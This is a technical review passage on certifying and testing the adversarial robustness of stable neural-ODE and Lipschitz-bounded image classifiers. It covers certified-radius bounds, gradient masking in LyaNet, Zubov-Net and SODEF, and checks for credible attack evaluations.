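Suppose the feature extractor φ has Lipschitz constant L, and the feature φ(x) lies at distance d from the edge of a proved region of attraction. For an altered input x′,

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

If the input changes by less than d/L, the feature moves by less than d and stays inside the region. The certified radius is therefore at least d/L, as long as every state in the region gets the right label. In the one-neuron classifier dz/dt = −z + tanh(2z), the region of attraction for class A is all positive numbers, so a feature at 0.6 has d = 0.6. With L = 20, the radius is 0.03. A radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), the usual ℓ2 benchmark for CIFAR-10, would require the feature to be about 2.8 from the edge.

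Only the ratio of d to L matters. Dividing all features by 100 also divides L and each feature's distance to the edge by 100, so the ratio stays the same.

The argument has a gap because a state in the region of attraction eventually converges to the right equilibrium but may not get close enough by time T, when the classifier assigns the label. Suppose again that the final layer reads the state at t = 1 and assigns class A only if the state is above 0.5. Only states that start above about 0.25 have passed 0.5 by then. The usable distance from 0.6 is therefore about 0.35 instead of 0.6, and the radius falls from 0.03 to about 0.018.

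A Lyapunov function makes this condition easy to check. Suppose V falls at a rate of at least κV throughout the proved region {V ≤ c}, and the final layer is correct wherever V ≤ m. A state that starts with V ≤ m · e^(κT) has V ≤ m by time T. The right d is therefore the distance to the edge of {V ≤ c′}, where c′ is the smaller of c and m · e^(κT). With c = 1, m = 0.1, κ = 0.5 and T = 1, c′ is only 0.165, and T would have to be at least 4.6 to use the whole region.

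### The bounds for LyaNet and Zubov-Net

In LyaNet the image drives the dynamics and every trajectory starts at the same state, so there is no starting feature whose distance one could measure. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues bound the effect of the image on V instead. If L is the largest factor by which a change in the image can alter dV/dt, a change of size ε weakens the decrease of V by at most Lε:

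dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε

Solving this as an equation gives the worst case. If δ is the guaranteed bound on the clean image's loss at t = 1, the altered image's loss is at most δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)). The label is correct when the loss is below log 2, so the guarantee holds if

δ ≤ log 2 − (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ))

With δ = 0.1 and κ = 5, this allows ε up to 2.99/L, which is about 0.30 for L = 10 and 0.003 for L = 1,000. The decrease condition has to hold at every state the altered image's trajectory visits, not only along the clean trajectory.

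Faster convergence, meaning a larger κ, also makes L larger, which limits the radius the formula can guarantee. Suppose a two-class model starts with equal probabilities, and two images of different classes are a distance D apart. Both trajectories start at the same state, so the dynamics have to push that state in opposite directions for the two images, and harder if κ is larger. L must therefore be at least 2κ · log 2/D, so the bound gives a radius of at most D/2, whatever κ is.

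Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues state the result for changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm and remark in the proof that the choice of norm is arbitrary. The bound has the same form in any norm, but the value of L depends on which norm is used. On CIFAR-10, L can be up to 55 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm as in ℓ2.

Zubov-Net's bound is closer to d/L. Luo and colleagues start from the value W of the correct class's function at the clean feature. An input change of size ε raises W by at most L_φ · L_W · ε, where L_φ and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the extractor and of W. W therefore stays below 1, the edge of the region, if ε is smaller than

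(1 − W)/(L_φ · L_W)

Their proof requires a consistency loss of exactly zero, which Zubov-Net can't reach with several classes. Its functions are below 1 at every state, so W < 1 doesn't establish which label the actual model assigns. Suppose W is 0.50 for the correct class and 0.51 for another at some state, the dynamics barely move that state, and L_φ · L_W = 10. The formula gives a radius of 0.05, but an input change just over 0.0005 could reverse the order of the two values. Luo and colleagues leave the case of a small but nonzero loss to future work. A sound version would replace 1 with a verified level c and add the finite-time condition.

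### An unconstrained extractor makes both bounds useless

Neither the LyaNet paper nor the Zubov-Net paper reports a certified radius. LyaNet computes its dynamics from the image with an ordinary ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, and Zubov-Net uses the same type of network as its extractor. Neither training method limits this network's Lipschitz constant.

The usual bound is the product of the layers' constants. If each of 18 layers can at most double a difference, the product is 2¹⁸, or 262,144, so a feature with d = 0.6 has a certified radius of 0.0000023. That is less than a thousandth of one brightness step. The LyaNet bound with δ = 0.1 and κ = 5 gives 0.000011. Zubov-Net gives no improvement, because 1 − W can't exceed 1.

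The product is usually much larger than the true Lipschitz constant, but the true constant can also be large. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56's lead for the correct class fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 image. The Lipschitz constant of the class scores is therefore at least 100. This lower bound comes from a single image, whereas a proof needs an upper bound that holds for all images.

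### Stability without a radius, and a radius without stability

A stable equilibrium doesn't imply a useful input radius. If an extractor that computes z(0) = Lx comes before the one-neuron classifier, the input x = 0.6/L has a true radius of 0.6/L. Raising L makes this radius arbitrarily small without changing the equilibrium or its region of attraction. A tighter bound can't help, because perturbing x by slightly more than 0.6/L can change the label. The system dz/dt = −z + 100x has the same problem.

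Nor does a certified classifier need an equilibrium. Consider a neural ODE with two coordinates,

dz₁/dt = z₁, dz₂/dt = 1

that starts at (x, 0) and labels the input by the sign of z₁(T). The second coordinate never stops moving, so the system has no equilibrium, and differences in z₁ grow by a factor of e^T. Yet the sign of z₁ never changes, so every input x has a certified radius of |x|. The dynamics magnify the disturbance, but they magnify the distance from the decision boundary by the same factor. An ordinary linear classifier is an even simpler case, since it has an exact radius and no dynamics at all.

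### Stability of single layers

An ordinary feedforward network has no equilibria, but some researchers still apply Lyapunov theory to it, one layer at a time. They prove bounded growth, meaning that a layer magnifies differences by at most a known factor. This doesn't imply that any state attracts its neighbours.

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, treat each layer as a control system whose input and output are the layer's activations. Its state consists of the weights, and time counts training steps, so nothing in this picture describes an image converging to a class. For changes Δu in a layer's input and Δy in its output, they want

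Δu · Δy > δ‖Δy‖² + ν‖Δu‖²

with δ > 0. If ν is also positive, this implies ‖Δy‖ < ‖Δu‖/δ, since Δu · Δy can't exceed ‖Δu‖ · ‖Δy‖. To obtain the property, they limit the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, to 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ. They then derive a condition on the layers' values of δ and ν under which the whole network has the property too.

The limit on the norm does not imply the inequality. A layer with the single weight −0.5 has a small norm, but its output falls when its input rises, so Δu · Δy is negative and the inequality fails for every positive δ and ν.

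For a three-layer MNIST network with δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the theory limits the change in the output to 1.375 times the change in the input. An attack of length ε = 0.1 should therefore move the output by at most 0.138, but in the paper's experiments it moved the output by 0.244 on average. Rahnama and colleagues list the bound as 0.435, which matches √(cε), with c = 1/δ² + 2ν/δ, whereas their corollary gives √c · ε. The two would agree if ε were a squared length. But the measured changes for ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 were 0.244, 0.490 and 0.736, which grow in proportion to ε, as expected if ε is a length.

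The method did make the network less sensitive. Without it, the same attack moved the output by 1.233, five times as far. The valid guarantee is the product of the layers' spectral norms, a Lipschitz bound that can be derived without Lyapunov theory. Rahnama and colleagues tested their networks with attacks and did not compute certified radii.

### Layers from gradient flows

A sounder link between dynamics and layers comes from gradient flows, in which a state moves straight downhill on a function F:

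dz/dt = −∇F(z)

If F is convex, two trajectories a and b never move apart. The rate of change of ½‖a − b‖² is −(a − b) · (∇F(a) − ∇F(b)), and for a convex function this is never positive. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, turned this fact into a layer. They prove that an Euler step preserves the property if the step length is at most 2/K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of ∇F. For a suitable F, the longest permitted step is

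z ← z − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wz + b)

This is a residual layer with Lipschitz constant at most 1 for any weights W and b. The tutorial *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) builds layers from the same flows.

With one neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes z − 2 · ReLU(z), which equals −|z|. Every negative number is a fixed point, and if the input changes from −3 to −3.1, the difference of 0.1 doesn't shrink however many times one applies the layer. These fixed points are Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

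Meunier and colleagues also show why a certificate should not be based on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J. The distance between two trajectories can grow at a rate up to the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part (J + Jᵀ)/2. If J has rows (−1, 100) and (0, −1), both of its eigenvalues are −1, but the symmetric part has an eigenvalue of 49.

Rotations, which preserve distances exactly, fit into the same framework. An Euler step of a rotation lengthens every vector slightly, so Meunier and colleagues use the midpoint method, which turns the step into multiplication by an orthogonal matrix. Other researchers had already built certified networks from such matrices.

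Dividing by ‖W‖² scales all neurons by the same number, even if only one direction of W is large. In 2023 Araujo and colleagues replaced this number with a separate one for each neuron in their SLL layer. In the simplest version, neuron i's divisor is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WWᵀ. For any choice of weights, subtracting WWᵀ from the diagonal matrix of these divisors leaves a diagonally dominant matrix, which keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

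### Certifying the label directly

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L needs no region of attraction. Let M be the lead of the highest class score over the next. An input change of Euclidean length ε moves the vector of scores by at most Lε, and the difference between two coordinates of a vector changes by at most √2 times the length of the vector's movement. The label is therefore constant within the radius

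M/(√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives versions for other norms. Computing M takes one pass through the network. A large lead alone does not show that a network is robust. On the image where ResNet-56 lost a lead of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, Brau and colleagues plotted a network with L = 1. Its certified radius was 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34. Training has to enlarge this lead, usually with a loss that penalises every image whose lead is below √2 · L · ε for a chosen ε.

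Bound propagation applies interval arithmetic or CROWN's linear bounds to the permitted range of every pixel. It certifies an image if its lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class is positive. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) repeats this test for a series of pixel-change limits up to 16/255 and records the largest one that each image passes. The method suits ℓ∞ changes and works well only if training has kept the bounds tight. The best CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues has 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 79.2% accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255 the certified accuracy drops to 35.8%.

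Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, is also a Lipschitz certificate, because the noise limits sensitivity. Let p(x) be the probability that the network chooses a class when the noise has standard deviation σ. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any network. The class keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, so the guaranteed radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)). The number of copies limits the radius one can prove. The smoothed CIFAR-10 networks in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* use σ = 0.25, 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, one can only prove that p is at least 0.9993, so the guaranteed radius can't exceed about 0.80.

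### Certified accuracy at the standard radius

Researchers usually compare Lipschitz-bounded networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), the radius at which FI-ODE certified 42.27% of CIFAR-10 images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best recent results in *LipNeXt*. They built their network from operations that preserve or shrink distances. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels at each position, and shifts move some channels to neighbouring positions. They use shifts instead of the usual convolutions because they proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. The nonlinearity takes the absolute value of some coordinates.

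Earlier methods computed each orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every training step. Hu and colleagues instead update the matrix by a small rotation, which they approximate with a few matrix multiplications, and correct the accumulated error once per epoch. The reduced computation let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results. CPL is Meunier and colleagues' layer, and BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025, is a network with orthogonal layers. "Generated images" means a diffusion model supplied additional training data.

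| Network | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FI-ODE | 78.3% | 42.3% | not reported |
| CPL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

CPL and FI-ODE have almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, but CPL's certified accuracy is 22 percentage points higher. CPL has no equilibrium at which an image must settle.

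ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and over a million photographs, is the largest data set on which these networks have certificates. LipNeXt certified 41.2% of its test images at radius 36/255 and classified 57.0% correctly when they were unaltered. A separately trained version certified 22.4% at radius 1. Methods that use random noise still do better at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5 and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75. The proofs for stable classifiers are far from working at ImageNet's scale, since FI-ODE's lattice would become too large even for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

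All these figures depend on L being a true upper bound. Power iteration, a common algorithm for the spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Mistakes in a certifier's code can also produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, 98.42% of MNIST test images were certified as robust at radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The same is true of a radius computed as d/L for a stable classifier.

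### What the equilibrium adds once L is under control

A region of attraction can certify a much larger radius than a Lipschitz constant if the dynamics separate the classes strongly. In the one-neuron classifier with T = 7, differences near 0 grow by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,097, so this is the Lipschitz constant of the map from z(0) to z(T). A state that starts at 0.6 ends near 0.9575, and dividing 0.9575 by 1,097 gives a certified radius of 0.0009. The region of attraction gives the exact radius, 0.6.

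But the region of attraction solves a problem that the dynamics created. A classifier that read the sign of z(0) directly would assign the same labels and have the same radius of 0.6, with nothing to integrate or verify.

The same holds more generally for two classes. The signed distance from an input to the decision boundary has Lipschitz constant 1, and a classifier that used it as its score would certify the largest possible radius for every input. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any function with the same constant on a bounded, closed set of inputs. So in principle, equilibria can't make larger certified radii possible, but they could still help training find a classifier with good radii. Lyapunov training more than doubled FI-ODE's certified accuracy, which is some evidence for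 this. But that training also raises the correct class's lead, which the networks with higher certified accuracy do directly through the loss.

Attraction protects against errors that arise inside the computation. Suppose rounding or faulty hardware adds an error of size up to w to dz/dt at every moment. If the dynamics only preserve distances, the accumulated error can reach wT after time T, but if they contract distances at rate κ, it stays below w/κ however long the system runs. With κ = 0.83 and T = 100, these bounds are 100w and about 1.2w. This protection doesn't enlarge the certified radius for an altered image, because the alteration enters through the extractor or the driving input.

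## Testing stability claims with attacks

Most classifiers trained for stability have no certified radius, so the evidence for their robustness is their accuracy under attack. This is an upper bound on their accuracy against the worst allowed disturbance, and stable dynamics can make the bound very loose. Contraction weakens a disturbance on its way to the final layer, but it also weakens the gradient that an attacker uses to find the disturbance.

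### How contraction hides adversarial examples

An attack such as PGD differentiates the loss with respect to the input. By the chain rule, that derivative contains the factor dz(T)/dz(0), the sensitivity of the final state to the starting state. In the one-neuron classifier dz/dt = −z + tanh(2z), this factor is about e^(−0.83T) near the equilibrium at 0.9575, which gives 0.015 at T = 5 and 0.0002 at T = 10.

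For starting states further away, any one-dimensional system dz/dt = f(z) has an exact formula:

dz(T)/dz(0) = f(z(T)) / f(z(0))

Moving the starting state forward by a small amount Δ puts the trajectory ahead by a time Δ/f(z(0)), and this time difference stays constant. At time T the state moves at speed f(z(T)), so the gap between the two trajectories is f(z(T)) · Δ/f(z(0)). The sensitivity is this gap divided by Δ, or f(z(T))/f(z(0)). From a start of 0.5, it is 0.03 at T = 5 and 0.0005 at T = 10.

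If an attacker may change this starting state by up to 0.6, adversarial examples exist between 0 and −0.1, because every state below 0 gets the wrong label. An attack whose steps equal the gradient of z(T) would miss them, because 100 such steps at T = 10 move the state by only about 0.05. As z(0) decreases, z(T) stays almost constant at 0.9575 until z(0) gets close to 0, where the sensitivity is e^10, about 22,000.

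PGD in the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop it. With exact arithmetic, it would reach −0.1 in a few steps. It fails when numerical errors are larger than the gradient. If the differential equation solver's errors change the computed slope by 0.001, PGD can still find the right direction from a slope of 0.03, but not from one of 0.0005.

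The usual loss, cross-entropy, can shrink the gradient further. With two classes, it equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's, and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). At m = 20, the slope is about −2 × 10⁻⁹. An attack that lowers m directly avoids this shrinkage, but not the shrinkage caused by the dynamics.

An attacker who knows the one-neuron system can easily avoid the problem. The label depends only on the sign of z(0), so the attacker can just lower z(0) and ignore the dynamics. Running the dynamics only to T = 1 also works, because the sensitivity there is still 0.66. Every adversarial example found either way also fools the classifier at T = 10.

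### A stabilised network that failed under other attacks

The researchers behind *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* built a defence, obtained excellent results with it, and then attributed those results to gradient masking. Their network, SONet, has two coupled states:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz), dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

Without σ and γ the motion is a rotation, which preserves distances. The stability theorem requires a small damping factor γ > 0, which gives every eigenvalue of the Jacobian a negative real part. The experiments, however, use γ = 0, so all the eigenvalues have real part zero and disturbances need not die out.

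A second network, SOBlock, is a ten-layer residual network with only its first layer replaced by such an ODE. Neither network had adversarial training. The table compares them with the ordinary residual network trained with TRADES, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.031 (about 8/255). SPSA uses no gradients and estimates how to change the input from the network's outputs at random nearby points. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, tries to reduce the correct class's lead in score instead of increasing the cross-entropy loss.

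| Accuracy | SONet | SOBlock | Residual network with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |
| CW | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |

SPSA uses less information than PGD, so it should be the weaker attack, as it was on the TRADES network. On the ODE networks, however, SPSA was far stronger, so PGD had missed adversarial examples that SPSA could find.

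The researchers blame adaptive solvers. Such a solver estimates its error at each step and shortens the step if the error exceeds a tolerance, so its steps shift when the input changes. With a tolerance of 0.1, an ordinary neural ODE's first step ended at time 0.262 after one PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000. They also trained larger SOBlock networks with different solvers. Twenty-step PGD reduced accuracy from over 92% to zero with two fixed-step solvers, but only to 71.2% with the adaptive solver Dopri5. An ordinary neural ODE's accuracy fell to 0% with fixed-step solvers and 42.7% with Dopri5, so the effect doesn't depend on the stabilising design.

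This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Each solver had its own trained network, so the weights differed too. Tightening Dopri5's tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 should also have removed most of the numerical error, yet accuracy under the same attack only fell to 63.9%. CW fooled SOBlock on every test image, which is evidence against its robustness whatever the mechanism.

### SODEF and the integration time

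SODEF, which uses penalties to hold features near stable equilibria, had impressive results under AutoAttack. This standard suite combines two versions of APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes), one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between class scores. It also includes FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Kang and colleagues report these accuracies for an ℓ2 limit of 0.5:

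| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, T = 5 | CIFAR-10, T = 10 | CIFAR-100, T = 5 | CIFAR-100, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.05% | 95.02% | 88.15% | 88.10% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 8.59% | 92.67% | 21.05% | 86.88% |
| APGD, score differences | 9.49% | 91.80% | 22.00% | 86.54% |
| FAB | 95.05% | 95.02% | 86.36% | 85.93% |
| Square | 80.30% | 85.55% | 87.05% | 86.75% |
| AutoAttack | 3.34% | 82.81% | 4.87% | 79.10% |

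Gradient masking explains the table's higher accuracy at T = 10 better than Kang and colleagues' view that disturbances die out if the dynamics run long enough. APGD fooled the CIFAR-10 network on most images at T = 5 but on almost none at T = 10. Square's results changed little, and on CIFAR-100 it fooled the network slightly more often at T = 10. If longer integration had removed the adversarial examples, Square should have found fewer of them on both data sets. FAB failed on every CIFAR-10 image even at T = 5, although APGD found adversarial examples within the limit for most of them.

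The improvement is also suspiciously abrupt. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 2.73% at T = 3 to 3.34% at T = 5, then from 4.52% at T = 6 to 80.16% at T = 8. Exponential contraction would reduce sensitivity by the same factor over each of these two-unit intervals. One would expect a sudden jump if the gradients had become too small for the computer's arithmetic. One could test this by finding adversarial images for a trained network at T = 5 and giving them to the same network at T = 10.

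(The CIFAR-100 figures at T = 10 are also inconsistent. The four attacks separately lowered accuracy by a total of 6.3 percentage points, so together they could not have lowered it by 9.0 on the same images. The figures probably come from different runs or subsets.)

Kang and colleagues reported a sign of gradient masking in their own defence, SODEF. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 55.59% under direct PGD but only 34% on adversarial images computed on an ordinary ResNet-18. An attack made without access to the defence should not do better than one with full access. They suggest that ODEs may mask gradients, and point out that 34% is still far above TisODE's 3.8% under direct PGD. Their direct attack was also crude. Each of its 20 steps was as long as the entire permitted change, so each pixel value could only be at its original value or at one of the two limits.

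In a later test on the version of SODEF with linear dynamics, Kang and colleagues found that direct PGD was more effective than adversarial images made on two substitute networks. Direct PGD left 29.2% accuracy, and the transferred images left 43.9% and 51.3%. The researchers concluded that the ODE layer does not mask gradients. But linear dynamics only multiply the state by a fixed matrix, so this version is the least likely to mask them.

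If SODEF masks gradients, adaptive step sizes are probably not the cause. Kang and colleagues tried five solvers, three of them with fixed steps, and accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack, stayed between 68.1% and 70.9%. Contraction is a more likely cause, and masking from contraction would also make another of their tests unreliable. In that test, they applied FGSM directly to the features, and at a limit of 0.5 SODEF kept 59.9% accuracy, compared with 18.5% for an ordinary neural ODE. FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean feature, where SODEF's training makes the dynamics contract.

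### The independent re-evaluation of SODEF

Kang and colleagues also attached SODEF to a feature extractor trained with TRADES, using T = 5. On CIFAR-10, SODEF raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The results for the individual ℓ∞ attacks again suggest gradient masking. SODEF raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points under the three attacks that use gradients, but by only 3 points under Square, which doesn't use them. Square was the weakest of the four attacks on the TRADES network without SODEF and the strongest with it.

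In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested this model with transfer attacks, which compute altered images on one network and try them on another. The original evaluation had included a transfer attack that ran AutoAttack on the TRADES network, but AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails or the network is already wrong. Since the TRADES network resists many attacks, roughly two thirds of the transferred images were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops once the label changes, so its images may lie only just beyond the TRADES network's decision boundary.

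Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 iterations of APGD on every image with three different losses. They counted an attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled SODEF. Accuracy on 1,000 test images was as follows:

| Limit | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

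The first and last columns differ by 17 and 9 images, which is weak evidence that SODEF made the network less robust but strong evidence against the reported improvement. The case against the improvement is stronger still because the attack never used SODEF's own gradients, and a better attack might lower SODEF's accuracy further. SODEF also doubled the time needed to classify an image.

Croce and colleagues tested only the TRADES version at T = 5, so their result doesn't directly refute the 79.10% at T = 10. But the signs of masking are stronger at T = 10, and that model's extractor had no adversarial training.

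The study tested SODEF and eight other defences that run an iterative computation for each input, and none of the nine was significantly better than an ordinary robust network. One of the others uses feedback control to correct a network's hidden states as they pass through the layers. Its reported accuracy at a perturbation limit of 2/255 was 34.5%, and the new attacks reduced it to 5.6%.

### LyaNet and Zubov-Net

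Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet with ten steps of PGD. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 (converted from error rates) was 41.0% for LyaNet and 24.3% for the same neural ODE with standard training. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 53.7% and 22.1%. For ℓ2 perturbations of about 0.5, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.7 percentage points. The path-integral version of LyaNet did worse than standard training at 8/255 on all three data sets.

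In the same test at 8/255, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 23.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ2 attack, it kept 59.9% on CIFAR-10 and 16.3% on CIFAR-100. In Kang and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack reduced an undefended CIFAR-100 network's accuracy to 0% with changes of almost the same size. Ten-step PGD therefore missed many adversarial examples, and LyaNet's lead may only mean that PGD missed more of them on LyaNet.

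The main tests of Zubov-Net have the same problem in a clearer form. Luo and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 accuracies (Jitter is an iterative attack that uses a different loss):

| Accuracy | ResNet-18, 8/255 | ResNet-18, 16/255 | Zubov-Net, 8/255 | Zubov-Net, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 39.66% | 30.99% | 56.83% | 53.77% |
| PGD, ten steps | 52.48% | 51.97% | 59.94% | 59.37% |
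| APGD, ten steps | 50.43% | 50.23% | 58.03% | 57.81% |
| Jitter, ten steps | 18.30% | 6.90% | 44.87% | 37.78% |

Doubling the perturbation limit barely helped PGD against ResNet-18. PGD was also weaker than FGSM, although ten gradient steps should work at least as well as one. The likely cause is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient almost disappears when a network is very confident. Jitter's much better results fit this explanation. Stable dynamics can't be the cause, since ResNet-18 has none.

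The choice of solver made little difference to Zubov-Net's accuracy. Its average under ten kinds of noise and attack was 67.4% with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.001 and 65.3% with fixed-step Euler integration.

Luo and colleagues also ran stronger tests at 16/255. VNI transfers images from an undefended ResNet-18 and a neural ODE.

| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | PGD | VNI | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
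| LyaNet | 55.16% | 22.87% | 16.15% | 4.32% |
| Zubov-Net | 59.37% | 23.11% | 24.91% | 6.84% |

Attacks without access to Zubov-Net's gradients lowered its accuracy much more than PGD did, and AutoAttack removed nearly all of its apparent robustness. Zubov-Net still beat LyaNet in every column, but three networks with adversarial training kept between 12.3% and 25.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zubov-Net combined with TRADES reached 25.8%, so the stability method added little, if anything, to adversarial training.

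Luo and colleagues call AutoAttack an adaptive attack. Researchers usually reserve that term for an attack designed against a particular defence, whereas AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks. An adaptive attack on Zubov-Net could avoid differentiating through the dynamics by changing the image until another class's function W has a low value at the extracted feature. The attacker would then test the changed image on the complete classifier.

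### Why noise tests are not enough

Studies of stable classifiers often report accuracy under random noise as well. Zubov-Net averaged 78.6% on CIFAR-10 images with eight kinds of noise and distortion, but ResNet-18 still averaged 73.7%. Noise lowers accuracy far less than an attack does, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial changes with random ones. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found a small adversarial change for about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.57% at up to five times the length and 40.57%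 at up to ten times. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was only 2.5% at ten times the length.

The cause is the number of dimensions. Suppose an image lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. Only the part of a change that points toward the boundary matters, and for a random change of length δ in n dimensions, this part typically has size δ/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so random noise of length 10ε typically moves the image only 0.18ε toward the boundary. Such noise has roughly a one in 70 million chance of crossing it. Sutton and colleagues prove that this chance falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

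Their networks failed under noise far more often than this calculation predicts. This may be because real boundaries curve, or because the attack did not find the shortest adversarial change. If the shortest change were half as long as the one the attack found, we would expect a few of the 2,000 random changes to cross even a flat boundary.

Testing a stability claim by simulating trajectories from randomly disturbed inputs can't rule out adversarial examples. It can show how a classifier performs with a noisy camera, which is a different and often easier requirement. Sutton and colleagues also found that adding noise during training lowered accuracy considerably and made little difference against adversarial attacks.

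### Checks for a credible evaluation

RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. To keep the comparison reliable, it excludes networks that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues count neural ODE layers among the iterative methods that need extra care, so AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test for them but not a sufficient one. The attacker should also know the full defence, including its solver and integration time.

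Several inexpensive checks would have exposed the problems described above:

- Run the same attack on an undefended network. If its accuracy doesn't drop to nearly zero at the usual limits, the attack is too weak to test a defence.
- Increase the limit until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so any accuracy above guessing is a failure of the attack.
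- Add steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling. SONet lost another 37 percentage points between 20 and 1,000 steps of PGD.
- Compare attacks with and without gradients, and include images transferred from similar networks. If a direct gradient attack does worse than these, the evaluation needs a better gradient attack.
- Measure how the size of the gradient changes with T, and try losses that do not vanish when the network is confident.
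- Compute gradients through a version of the model that is easier to differentiate, then test the images on the real one. The attacker can shorten T, use a fixed-step solver or treat the dynamics as the identity when computing gradients.
- Combine the results image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. On 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

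Even a classifier that passes all these checks may have no provable robustness, like the FI-ODE variant with 74.81% robust and 0% certified accuracy.
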